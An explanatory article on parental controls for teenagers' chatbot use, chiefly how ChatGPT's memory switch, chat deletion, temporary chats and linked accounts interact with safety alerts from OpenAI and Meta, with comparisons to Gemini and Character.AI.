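# Parental controls over chatbot memory and chat history for teenagers

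## Memory, chat history and linked teen accounts

Parental controls for chatbots are settings that let a parent or guardian limit how a teenager uses a conversational AI program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some, such as set hours when the app will not open and a filter on graphic content, resemble those on games consoles. Others concern the information that a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. OpenAI launched its controls on 29 September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) lists among them a switch that turns off ChatGPT's memory and a system for contacting parents when trained reviewers see signs that a teenager is in acute distress. Meta followed in 2026 with alerts and lists of topics for parents whose teenagers talk to its assistant, Meta AI.

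A parent can reasonably want both the memory switch and the alert, but the two conflict. A chatbot that brings up last month's breakup unprompted may feel more like a friend, which some parents will not want for their child. But a teenager's slow decline may show only across several weeks of chats, so anything that breaks up that record may also hide the decline. How serious the conflict is depends on what a company keeps and who can use it, and the word "memory" is too vague to make either clear.

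### What the model receives

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model keeps nothing about a user between conversations. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots work around this. When a user sends a message, the company's software combines it with the company's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Engineers call this combined text the context window. The model writes a reply to it, and for the next message the software builds it again with the latest exchange added.

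A new chat starts with almost no context. Suppose a boy writes on Sunday night that he has not slept for three days, and on Monday opens a new chat to ask how much coffee is too much. A chatbot without memory will answer as it would for anyone.

Memory, the information a chatbot carries from earlier chats into later ones to personalise its replies, adds text to the bundle. In ChatGPT it has two sources. *Saved memories* are separate notes about the user, such as "is vegetarian" or "has a chemistry exam in June". ChatGPT writes some of these notes at the user's request and others on its own. The second source is *information drawn from past chats*, which OpenAI added on 10 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the chatbot could from then on draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes.

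Information drawn from past chats is harder to track than a list of notes because it changes as the system revises what seems useful. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, also describes a newer version of memory that continually updates one broad summary of the user. Users can read and correct this summary on the settings screen, but it is high-level, so a teenager who checks it does not see everything that might affect the next reply.

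*Chat history* is the stored record of past conversations, which can exist whether or not the chatbot draws on it. OpenAI has a confusingly named setting, "Reference chat history", which controls whether ChatGPT uses old conversations to personalise new ones. Turning it off does not delete the old ones.

If a girl tells ChatGPT that her parents are divorcing, that fact may later be in the original chat, in a saved memory and in the material ChatGPT has drawn from her past chats. The saved memory can remain after she deletes the chat, and the chat remains if she deletes only the memory. To remove the fact completely, she has to delete it from each of these places and from any uploaded files or connected apps that mention the divorce. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

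### Resets

A reset is any act that cuts a chatbot off from earlier context. There are several ways to do it, and they are less alike than the single word suggests:

- **Switching memory off.** ChatGPT stops personalising replies with what it remembered. The old chats stay, and if someone turns memory on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from them.
- **Deleting memories.** The notes go, but the conversations behind them remain.
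- **Deleting chats.** The conversations go, though saved memories made from them may remain.
- **Using a temporary chat.** The conversation stays out of the visible history and creates no memories.
- **Starting a new account.** The chatbot begins with no memories and no history of this user, and the new account has no link to a parent until somebody sets one up.

Deletion is the only one of these actions that a parent or teenager can't undo. A parent who switches memory off can switch it back on, and the chatbot can still draw on the old chats.

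Jazlan and colleagues found private or temporary modes on seven of the 20 chatbots they studied, and describe these modes as having no access to earlier memories. That is no longer quite true of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user chooses before the first message whether the chat is "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized". A personalised temporary chat can use existing memories but adds nothing to them. The user can also save the conversation, which turns it into an ordinary chat. If they don't, OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

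Teenagers may reset a chat for reasons other than concealment. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded where the data went. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from the conversation to a Microsoft service that records what happens on a web page. Private modes substantially reduced this tracking. A 16-year-old with that question has a sensible reason to want a chat that leaves less data behind.

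### Risk that builds up over weeks

Longitudinal risk is danger that shows in a pattern across many chats but may not be visible in any one of them. In an invented example, Sam, who is 15, asks a chatbot to help him write a polite message saying he is leaving the school band. Nine days later, in a new chat, he asks for a fair way to divide his comics among his friends. The week after that, he asks for help with a letter for his little sister to open when she turns 18.

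Each request is ordinary, and a chatbot that received only one would have no reason to do anything but help. Someone who read all three in a row would want to ask Sam how he is, because he is withdrawing from an activity, giving his things away and writing what could be a goodbye.

The three chats would also make sense if his family were moving to Australia. A record across weeks makes it possible to notice a pattern that needs asking about, but not to know what explains it, so a system that looks across chats will raise some false alarms as well as catch some real danger.

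If Sam had asked about the comics in a temporary chat, or deleted that conversation afterwards, a later review of his history would show only that he had left the band and written to his sister, which is a much weaker signal. If memory is off but all three chats are still stored, the outcome depends on whether the company has another way to connect them.

OpenAI has built safety summaries for ChatGPT, which are short factual notes on earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that one conversation may contain faint signs of trouble, and that a later request may look benign to a system without access to those signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. At launch, the feature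 covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

### One record, three uses

Stored chats can help personalise replies, detect danger, or show a parent what a teenager is doing. These uses can be separated, although people often talk as if they cannot. A parent can refuse a chatbot that remembers everything without giving up on anybody noticing a crisis.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's safety summaries separate from the memory it uses for personalisation, and turning memory off does not disable what the company calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT can therefore stop mentioning a teenager's chemistry exam and still, at least in principle, treat a request with more caution because of something the teenager wrote ten days earlier. This design shows that detecting risk does not technically require a chatbot to personalise its conversations, though OpenAI's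 description of its own system does not establish how well the system works.

Companies can also detect risky conversations without showing parents ordinary chats. Sometimes the chatbot responds only within the conversation, by declining to give a harmful detail or pointing the user to help. In other cases, the company sends a parent a safety alert, a warning that the teenager may be in danger, without the transcript. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes such a system, in which an AI program flags chats that suggest suicide or self-harm and people review them before any alert goes out.

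Meta also gives supervising parents a summary of the topics their teenager raised, even when there is no danger, but doesn't show them the messages. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that the summary covers the past seven days and uses headings such as "School" or "Health and Wellbeing". Sam's parents might learn from it that he had been writing, but they would have to be very alert to infer the letter from that.

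All three uses start from the same stored text. Stopping one use can leave the others running, but deleting the text may damage all of them. A parent who dislikes how chummy the chatbot has become only needs to turn off memory. Deleting the chats as well could leave a detection system without the earlier weeks of conversation it would need to analyze. If a teenager fears that a parent will read the chats, limits on what the parent can see can address that without deleting anything.

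### How a parent and a teenager link accounts

A linked teen account belongs to a user aged 13 to 17 and is connected by invitation to a parent's or guardian's account. In ChatGPT, either person can send the invitation by text message or email, and the accounts are linked only after the other accepts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent of a linked teenager manages certain settings, including whether ChatGPT may use saved memories. The teenager can see those settings but not change them, and the parent cannot read the teenager's conversations.

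A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If a teenager lives in two households, only the linked adult can manage the parental settings and receive alerts.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent loses control of the settings and receives no further safety alerts for that account. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* called this the main catch at launch. It matters because the link depends on the teenager's continuing consent, and a teenager who wants to hide something has the most reason to withdraw it.

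OpenAI places users in the teen version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. An adult wrongly estimated to be under 18 can leave this version by verifying their age.

Placing a teenager in the teen version does not link their account to a parent's. An unlinked 15-year-old gets the stricter content rules, but OpenAI has no parent to alert.

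### Chronology

The controls arrived quickly, under pressure from a lawsuit. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

- **2 September 2025:** OpenAI, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), promises account linking, distress notifications and a way to disable "memory and chat history".
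- **29 September 2025:** OpenAI launches parental controls, with a switch for memory.
- **6 November 2025:** OpenAI publishes its framework for teenagers' use of AI, announced in *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025).
- **April 2026:** Meta begins showing supervising parents topic summaries from Meta AI.
- **14 May 2026:** OpenAI describes its safety summaries.
- **13 July 2026:** OpenAI extends parent notifications to bans for violent activity, in an update to *Introducing parental controls*.
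- **16 July 2026:** Meta starts sending alerts about suicide and self-harm, as Najib and Dunn (2026) report in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*.
- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and adds notifications related to eating disorders.
- **30 October 2026:** OpenAI plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account over repeated talk of violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.
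- **6 November 2026:** Google appears to be building self-harm alerts for its chatbot Gemini but has not released them, according to Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*.

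## What the memory switch changes and what it leaves in place

Once a parent and a teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts, the parent gets a screen with eleven settings. Only one, called "Reference saved memories", concerns memory. Turning it off does more than the name suggests, because it also stops ChatGPT from using past chats to personalise its replies. It does not clear the record of those chats.

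### What happens when a parent turns it off

According to OpenAI's help page on memory, turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history". Once that second setting is off, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. In the meantime, ChatGPT neither saves memories nor uses them when it replies, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

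When a parent turns memory off, the notes ChatGPT has already saved seem to remain. An older help page, *Memory FAQ*, said that turning saved memory off would not delete anything ChatGPT had already remembered. In the current version, some users have a command called "Delete and turn off memory", but it is next to the memory summary in the user's own settings, and the parent's list of controls has no equivalent. A mother can therefore stop ChatGPT from using a note about the girl her son likes, but she can't use her own account to delete it.

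If a parent turns memory back on, ChatGPT can create new memories from the teenager's old chats, and OpenAI makes no exception for chats from the period when memory was off. Suppose Sam's mother turns memory off on 1 March and on again on 1 June, and Sam keeps using ChatGPT all spring. OpenAI should have deleted what ChatGPT had derived from his earlier chats by 31 March, but in June ChatGPT can create new memories from his chats in both February and April.

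According to OpenAI's current article on parental controls, a change to a setting may apply only to new conversations, while existing ones keep their previous settings. The article does not specify which settings this affects, so a parent who has just turned memory off may want to ask the teenager to start a new chat.

Even after the memory switch has taken full effect, the chatbot can still use earlier messages in the same chat. If a teenager returns to the same thread every night for two months, the chatbot can pick up from the night before because the thread is still in its context window. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the beginning of a very long thread may drop out. The continuity that remains is a serious gap for a parent worried about attachment, because a teenager who treats the chatbot as a confidant could easily do so in one thread.

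Custom instructions leave a smaller gap. They are standing directions that tell ChatGPT about the user and how the user wants it to reply. OpenAI treats them as separate from memory, and they do not appear among the parental settings. A 15-year-old could write half a page about his life there and might get back a fair amount of the personalisation his parents had turned off.

The effect of turning memory off also depends on the account. When OpenAI extended the use of past chats to free accounts in June 2025, it gave them a lightweight version that kept short-term continuity between chats, while paid accounts got a version that built a longer-term understanding of the user. For a teenager on a free account, turning memory off may have removed a few weeks of context at most.

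It is not entirely clear how the switch affects the newer version of memory, which uses a single broad summary. OpenAI tells parents that they can manage "supported memory controls" for a linked teenager but does not list those controls on its memory page. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* describes the switch as covering personalisation from past conversations in general. That is probably right, since turning off saved memories also turns off the use of chat history. But OpenAI still uses the older system's name on the parent's screen, and it should say what the switch does to the newer one.

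Parents also lack a middle setting. An ordinary user can keep saved memories on and turn off only the use of past chats, so that ChatGPT remembers a peanut allergy the user asked it to remember but does not draw on old conversations. Many families might like that arrangement, but the parent's screen has only one switch. OpenAI does not explain whether the teenager can choose the middle setting while the parent leaves saved memories on.

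### The defaults, and who is stuck with them

OpenAI now says in *Parental controls in ChatGPT* that "Reference saved memories" is on by default where available but may be off in some regions, which it does not name. Engadget attributes the regional difference to local regulations. An earlier version of OpenAI's article listed the default simply as on.

In regions where memory is on by default, it stays on if a parent links the accounts and changes no settings. A parent who links accounts mainly to receive safety alerts could easily miss that setting. Engadget's guide recommends turning memory off and quotes Josh Golin, director of the child-safety group Fairplay, who counts it among "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT.

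The rule that a linked teenager can't change the parent's settings applies whether the parent has turned memory on or off. Read literally, it prevents a teenager from turning memory back on, but also prevents a 16-year-old who finds memory creepy from turning it off. She would have to persuade her parent, delete memories as they appear, or unlink the accounts and lose the alerts. She could also use an unpersonalised temporary chat, if her account offers one.

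The "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI can use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. Its default for linked teenagers has also changed, from off in the earlier article to on in the current one. The setting is separate from the memory switch, so turning memory off does not stop this use of the chats. OpenAI does not say whether the setting changed for families who linked their accounts while the default was off, so those families may want to check it.

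### The promise of control over "chat history"

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI promised to let parents disable features "including memory and chat history". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) repeated the phrase. When the controls launched on 29 September, OpenAI's list included turning off memory but no longer mentioned chat history. None of the eleven settings now on the parent's screen has "chat history" in its name, and none lets a parent delete a conversation or stop ChatGPT from storing new ones.

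Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it meant by "chat history." In April 2025 it used the phrase, in quotation marks, for the half of memory that ChatGPT draws from past chats. If it meant the same thing in September, it kept its promise, because the single switch turns off both halves.

Most parents would take "chat history" to mean the list of old conversations down the side of the screen. On that reading, OpenAI offered to let parents stop ChatGPT from keeping the list but never provided that control. Such a switch is plausible, since OpenAI still advises users troubleshooting missing conversations to check that a setting called "Chat history & training" is on.

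The narrower meaning, that parents can stop ChatGPT from using old chats, seems more likely given how OpenAI was using the words that spring. OpenAI could have avoided the confusion with one sentence at launch. The two meanings have very different consequences for safety, because stopping ChatGPT from using old chats leaves the evidence of a teenager's bad month in place, while control over the stored chats could have let a parent prevent that evidence from building up.

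### Deleting, archiving and temporary chats

Parents can't delete a teenager's chats, but teenagers probably can, though OpenAI does not say so outright. *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* gives instructions for users in general and mentions no age limit. A user can delete a single conversation from the sidebar, or all conversations, including those in projects, from the data settings. None of the parental controls would prevent this. *ChatGPT for Teens*, the help article where a parent would look for a special rule, does not mention deleting chats.

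If that reading is right, the parent decides whether ChatGPT may use the record to personalise replies, but the teenager decides whether to keep or delete it.

When a teenager deletes a chat, it disappears from view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep the chat longer if it has security or legal obligations to do so, or if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account. A chat without those details could be useful for research, but nobody could use it to notice that a particular teenager is in trouble.

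During those 30 days, the family can't recover the chat, even through OpenAI's support staff. OpenAI tells parents that its support staff can't provide transcripts, so a parent couldn't get one from them even if the chat hadn't been deleted.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file that ChatGPT has saved separately in the user's library. If Sam had turned his sister's letter into a document and ChatGPT had saved it to his library, the letter could still be in his account after he deleted the conversation about it.

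Archiving is gentler than deleting and probably too little known. It removes a chat from the sidebar but keeps it in the account until the user deletes it. A girl who is tired of her brother reading over her shoulder can get most of the privacy she wants this way without losing her chats. Archiving doesn't make ChatGPT forget, though. OpenAI says users who want a fact gone from memory must remove it from their archived chats too.

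OpenAI leaves the same question open for temporary chats as for deletion. Its help article on temporary chats does not mention teenagers or parental controls, and the parent's screen has no switch to turn these chats off. The article does say that account restrictions take priority over the choice between a personalised and an unpersonalised temporary chat. So a teenager whose parent has turned memory off presumably cannot get it back by picking "Personalized".

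If teenagers can use temporary chats, the only trace of one that the user did not save is the copy that OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days. Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how slowly a problem develops. Sam's three requests span a little over two weeks, so a copy of the first could still exist when he makes the third. If he had spread them over a school term, the early copies would have been gone by then. OpenAI says that it keeps these copies for safety purposes but does not say whether any person or system compares them.

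### The safety uses that stay on

OpenAI still uses context for limited safety purposes when memory is off, and it does the same in temporary chats, including unpersonalised ones. If Sam had earlier written something alarming in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT could in principle consider that when he opened a temporary chat to ask about dividing up his comics. Neither the parent's screen nor the memory settings described in OpenAI's help pages include a switch for this.

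It is much less clear whether information can travel the other way, because OpenAI does not say whether something worrying in a temporary chat can produce a safety summary for use in later conversations. It also does not say how many days it keeps safety summaries, or what happens to one when the user deletes the chat behind it. If the summary remains, deleting a chat for privacy has little effect on safety, but if OpenAI deletes the two together, a teenager could remove weeks of warning signs without meaning to.

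Ordinary memory may never have been very useful as a safety record. When OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. That rule was sensible for privacy, but it would also have excluded much of what someone looking for signs of danger would want to know. Memory has expanded a lot since then, and OpenAI may have changed the rule. Still, a parent who turns off memory because the chatbot has become too familiar probably gives up less protection than it might seem, if the separate safety system works.

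The switch also does not affect whether parents can receive safety alerts. OpenAI requires the accounts to be linked for alerts, but its description of them does not list having memory on as a requirement.

### Unlinking and turning 18

OpenAI does not say what happens to the memory setting when a parent or teenager unlinks their accounts. It does say that unlinking removes a parent's restriction on Health, which lets a teenager connect medical and fitness data. If a parent had turned memory off, it might stay off until the teenager changes it, or it might go back to the default.

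This makes little difference to a teenager who unlinked to get memory back, since he can presumably now turn it on himself. It matters more to one who unlinked to escape quiet hours and has never thought about memory. If the setting goes back to on, she will start getting personalised replies that nobody chose, and ChatGPT will be able to draw on chats from the months when her parent had memory switched off.

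According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a teenager approaching 18 gets about a week's notice and then a reminder, and OpenAI also notifies a linked parent. The link then ends, and the account holder gets full control of the settings. OpenAI removes the teen protections but leaves other existing settings unchanged. If a parent had turned memory off, it should therefore stay off until the account holder turns it on.

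The old chats should stay as well. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, and it doesn't mention deleting them when the user turns 18. Someone who joined at 13 could bring five years of chats into an adult account, and turning memory on would let ChatGPT draw on all of them. Some people will like that, but others would surely want to be asked first. The notice OpenAI sends before the change would be a good place to ask.

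The date of the change can also be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account leaves the teen version when a verified birth date shows that the user has turned 18, or when ChatGPT determines that they are an adult. If the system misjudges a 16-year-old, the parent's control over memory ends two years early. The week's notice gives the parent a chance to spot the mistake, but only the teenager can verify their age. If they do so after the change, the family may have to link the accounts again. OpenAI is still rolling out these automatic transitions, so they don't apply to every account yet.

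### Memory and history controls at other companies

ChatGPT's single switch looks less limited when compared with what other companies offer. The table lists the controls that each company describes for guardians. The rows are not strictly comparable because the age groups differ.

| Chatbot and account | Guardian's control over memory | Guardian's control over stored chats | Control over access |
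|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linked teen account (13 to 17) | One switch, covering saved memories and past chats | None listed | Quiet hours |
| Gemini, Family Link account (under 13) | None listed; Google does not offer saved information to under-18s | No switch for Gemini chats; the parent can delete the child's whole Google account | Parent turns Gemini on or off |
| Meta AI, supervised teen account | None listed | None listed; the parent sees topics but not messages | Parent cannot turn the assistant off, under the plans of October 2025 |
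| Character.AI, under 18 | Does not arise for open-ended chat | Does not arise for new open-ended chats | Company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 |

Google made more of these decisions itself. Its chatbot, Gemini, can refer to a user's past chats and offers temporary chats, both of which Google announced for general users in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Gemini can also store facts and preferences that a user asks it to keep, much like ChatGPT's saved memories. This feature is not currently available to anyone under 18, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, so parents don't need a switch for it.

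According to Google's guidance, parents of children under 13 can turn Gemini on or off through Family Link, Google's app for supervising a child's account. Access is off by default. Google also says that "Keep Activity", the setting that stores Gemini conversations in the account, is not available for this age group. That suggests that a 10-year-old builds up little or no lasting history in Gemini, which is good for privacy but makes it harder for anyone to spot a pattern across weeks. Google does not offer Gemini to supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

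Parents using Family Link also have broader control over their child's data than ChatGPT parents do, but the controls are blunt. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* says they can choose whether the child can manage settings such as the record of web and app activity. Google also tells children that their parents can delete their entire account, though that would be a drastic way to limit what a chatbot remembers.

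Meta focused instead on which chatbots a teenager can talk to. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) set out Meta's plans to let parents block individual AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them. Meta's general assistant would remain available, and Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn it off. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters altogether while it redesigned them, according to The American Bazaar's *Meta lets parents track teens' AI chats across Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

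Meta lets supervising parents see the recent topics a teenager has discussed with its assistant, but it describes no parental switch to stop the assistant from remembering them. In ChatGPT, parents can turn memory off but have no listed way to see recent topics.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, removed chats for minors, which eliminated most of the problem for them. It is unclear whether Microsoft's Copilot or xAI's Grok lets a guardian control memory or history.

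A guardian's hold on any of these controls depends on whether the child can leave supervision. Children supervised through Google's Family Link used to be able to opt out on their own once they turned 13. In January 2026, after public criticism, Google announced that they would need a parent's approval (Creative Collaboration, *Google changes key parental control setting in wake of high-profile criticism*, 2026). In ChatGPT, a 13-year-old can still end the link to a parent's account on their own.

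## What parents are told: safety alerts and topic summaries

When a parent's account is linked to a teenager's ChatGPT account, OpenAI contacts the parent only in limited situations, such as a serious concern about self-harm. It lists no regular reports, so the parent may hear nothing for months. Meta also sends alerts, and it keeps a running list of topics that a supervising parent can open at any time. Neither company shows parents what the teenager wrote.

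### How a message becomes an alert at OpenAI

If a 15-year-old girl tells ChatGPT that she has been thinking about hurting herself, software detects it first. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company runs automated tools on users' messages, the chatbot's replies and uploaded files. An earlier version of OpenAI's parental-controls article mentioned only prompts as the trigger for self-harm alerts, so what she types probably matters more than how ChatGPT answers.

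If the software flags a teenager's message, a small team of specially trained reviewers judges whether the teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI contacts the parent only if the reviewers think so. At launch, OpenAI planned to alert parents by email, text message and push notification together unless they had opted out, and parents can now choose among these methods. Alerts are on by default, but OpenAI may not be able to send them until a few hours after the accounts are linked.

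OpenAI limits its safety alerts to a brief description of the type of concern, with support resources where available. In a self-harm case, a parent would learn that OpenAI has a serious concern, but not what the teenager wrote or, going by OpenAI's list of what alerts contain, whether the teenager had written anything like it before. OpenAI advises parents to ask about immediate safety and listen without judgment, so in practice they have to learn the rest from the teenager.

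OpenAI's current help article doesn't give parents a waiting time for alerts, and it warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring. At launch, the security company Bitdefender wrote that OpenAI would try to reach parents within a few hours once reviewers had confirmed a concern. OpenAI has since set a shorter target in an announcement about adults, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), where it aims to review safety notifications in under one hour. It may well apply the same target to parental alerts, since trained reviewers handle both. But the target covers only the review, and a parent who is asleep may not see the alert until morning.

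Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had not disclosed by August 2026 how long alerts take to arrive. They also asked how many families had linked accounts and how often the system fails to send a needed alert. They wrote for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children. OpenAI had worked with the group on the controls, and Torney had called them "a good starting point" in the launch announcement.

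OpenAI gives adults more control than teenagers over who is told about a crisis. With Trusted Contact, which launched in May 2026, a user aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can name one adult, who has a week to accept and, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, doesn't need a ChatGPT account. The process is much like the parental one, except that a conversation goes to a human reviewer only after ChatGPT has warned the user, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT also suggests ways to start talking to the contact, so the user can do so before any alert is sent. A teenager can send the invitation to link accounts herself, but only to a parent or guardian, so she can't choose to have OpenAI alert a school counsellor instead. OpenAI also describes no advance warning for teenagers, so she may first learn about an alert from her parent.

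Alerts stop when the link ends. If a girl unlinks her account the morning after a difficult conversation with her mother, her mother is notified of the unlinking but may get no messages after that.

### From self-harm to violence and eating disorders

OpenAI's alerts covered only self-harm at first. The company has since added violence and disordered eating, with different rules for each.

OpenAI added violence alerts in July 2026, starting with notices to parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI said the alerts were not meant for fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions.

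However, a ban is a rather late point for a parent to learn of a problem. OpenAI is gradually rolling out two notices that could arrive sooner, one when ChatGPT ends a conversation over a serious concern about violence and another when OpenAI temporarily suspends the account for the same reason. A suspension limits access for a period, while a ban is permanent, and users can appeal either. In violence cases, parents learn that OpenAI has acted against the account, but they may learn of a self-harm concern even though the account keeps working as before.

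OpenAI added disordered eating to its safety alerts in August 2026. Reviewers look for behaviours that may be associated with it and could signal a health concern. One conversation may not be enough to recognise them. A girl who asks how many calories are in an apple is probably curious, but if she asks about everything she eats, every night for a month, someone should check on her. OpenAI does not say whether its reviewers compare conversations from different days.

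The alerts also depend on which part of ChatGPT the teenager uses. Alerts about disordered eating apply only to ordinary chats, not to ChatGPT Work (the mode for longer tasks) or Codex (the coding tool). Notices about ended conversations and suspensions exclude both of these and voice mode. OpenAI lists no such limits for self-harm alerts.

Reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out. For violence, OpenAI says only that the review process may be different, so a parent can't assume that a person has read the conversation before the alert is sent.

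### Meta's list of topics

Meta sorts what a teenager asks Meta AI into 16 broad topics, such as Academics and Writing, and shows a supervising parent up to ten topics from the last seven days. The teenager can see the topics too. A question about photosynthesis appears as Academics, and a request for an easy after-school snack appears as Lifestyle. The topic appears even if Meta AI didn't answer the question.

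When the feature launched in April 2026 in the US, UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil, Meta said that parents could tap on a topic to see the categories inside it. Meta lists every category under a topic whenever a teenager has touched on any one of them. Health and Well-being, for example, includes physical health, emotional health, and substance use and recovery. Parents see the same entry for a question about taping a sprained ankle as for one about drinking too much, so they may worry about a harmless question or mistake a serious one for something minor.

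If a teenager covers more than ten topics in a week, some will be missing from the list, and Meta does not explain how it chooses which ones to include. Very short messages may produce no topic. At launch, Meta showed the topics for one app at a time, so a parent who looked only at Instagram could miss a conversation on Messenger.

Meta presents the list as a way to start a conversation. The company worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on tips for parents, including a suggestion to look at the topics with the teenager instead of checking alone. That seems like good advice, and it is easier to follow when the teenager can already see the same list. Seeing the list also shows the teenager how little their parents can learn from it.

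### Meta's alerts about suicide and self-harm

A parent who saw only the topic "Health and Well-being" would not know that a teenager was in crisis, so the alerts Meta added in July 2026 matter much more for safety. Meta's AI system flags chats in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even if the reference is subtle, and a person reviews each flagged chat. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

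OpenAI accepts some false alarms too, but it describes its threshold as acute distress or a serious concern. Going by the wording, Meta's threshold is lower. A teenager who writes "I could just die" after failing a driving test may be more likely to set off an alert from Meta than from OpenAI, but this is a guess without figures on how many alerts each company sends. Meta also ties its human review to the period while it is still improving detection, so it could drop the review later.

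The alerts started in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to offer them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026. In Australia they cover only 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Capital Brief's *Meta rolls out self harm alerts for teen accounts*. The alerts have since reached Vietnam. *Thanh thiếu niên liên tiếp tìm kiếm từ khóa về tự tử*, in the newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports that they cover chats on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

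Parents receive Meta's alert by text, email or WhatsApp, and in the app. Like OpenAI's alert, it leaves out the conversation and offers advice and helplines. The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026) quotes John Ackerman, a clinical expert, who warned that such alerts could become "lip service" unless they are easy to use and lead to real action. His concern is fair for both companies' alerts, since they give a frightened parent very little information.

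A parent may also fail to see the alert in time. When OpenAI launched its controls, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. Meta is building a way to call emergency services about chats with Meta AI. Meta says it contacted emergency services more than 19,000 times in 2025 about Facebook and Instagram posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide.

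Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Minors can no longer use its open-ended chat, so there are fewer conversations to report to parents. By early November 2026, Google had not released self-harm alerts for Gemini.

### A single event or a pattern over time

A safety alert describes a single event. OpenAI's sample alert for a trusted contact refers to "a conversation". The parental version is similar, according to Bitdefender's description at launch, and tells parents that their child may have mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Neither OpenAI nor Meta says that it tells parents how many worrying conversations came before, or says whether a second alert would mention the first.

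Meta's alerts come closest to reporting a pattern when they cover teenagers' searches rather than their chats. Meta announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that it would alert parents if a teenager repeatedly tried to search Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. It extended these alerts to Facebook in October 2026. Parents who open an alert see a full-screen message explaining that the searches were repeated, according to Scripps News' *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*.

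Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* quotes Meta's threshold as "a few searches within a short period of time". Meta does not define the period, but it sounds more like an evening than a month. A teenager who searches once a week for months might never reach the threshold, even though that is at least as worrying as three searches in an hour.

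The topic list covers a longer period but shows parents much less. If Sam had used Meta AI, his message about leaving the band might have appeared as Writing, and his question about the comics as Entertainment. He sent these nine days apart, so they would never have appeared in the same seven-day list. To connect them, his parents would have had to check every week and remember what they had seen. Even then, they would have seen two ordinary interests for a 15-year-old.

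Meta doesn't say whether parents can see how often a topic came up, so one question about sleep could produce the same entry as forty messages about not sleeping. Parents largely depend on Meta to notice a pattern.

### Earlier, deleted and temporary chats

It is unclear how far back OpenAI looks before it alerts a parent. The most relevant description is in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which concerns violence and the enforcement of the company's rules. When OpenAI's software flags an account or a conversation, trained staff consider the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time.

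This probably applies to alerts about violence bans, because the reviewers who decide on a ban would have that context. OpenAI mentions parental alerts about acute distress in the same announcement, but doesn't say whether the reviewers who handle them can look back in the same way. It would be strange if they had less context for assessing a teenager's suicide risk than for assessing a threat.

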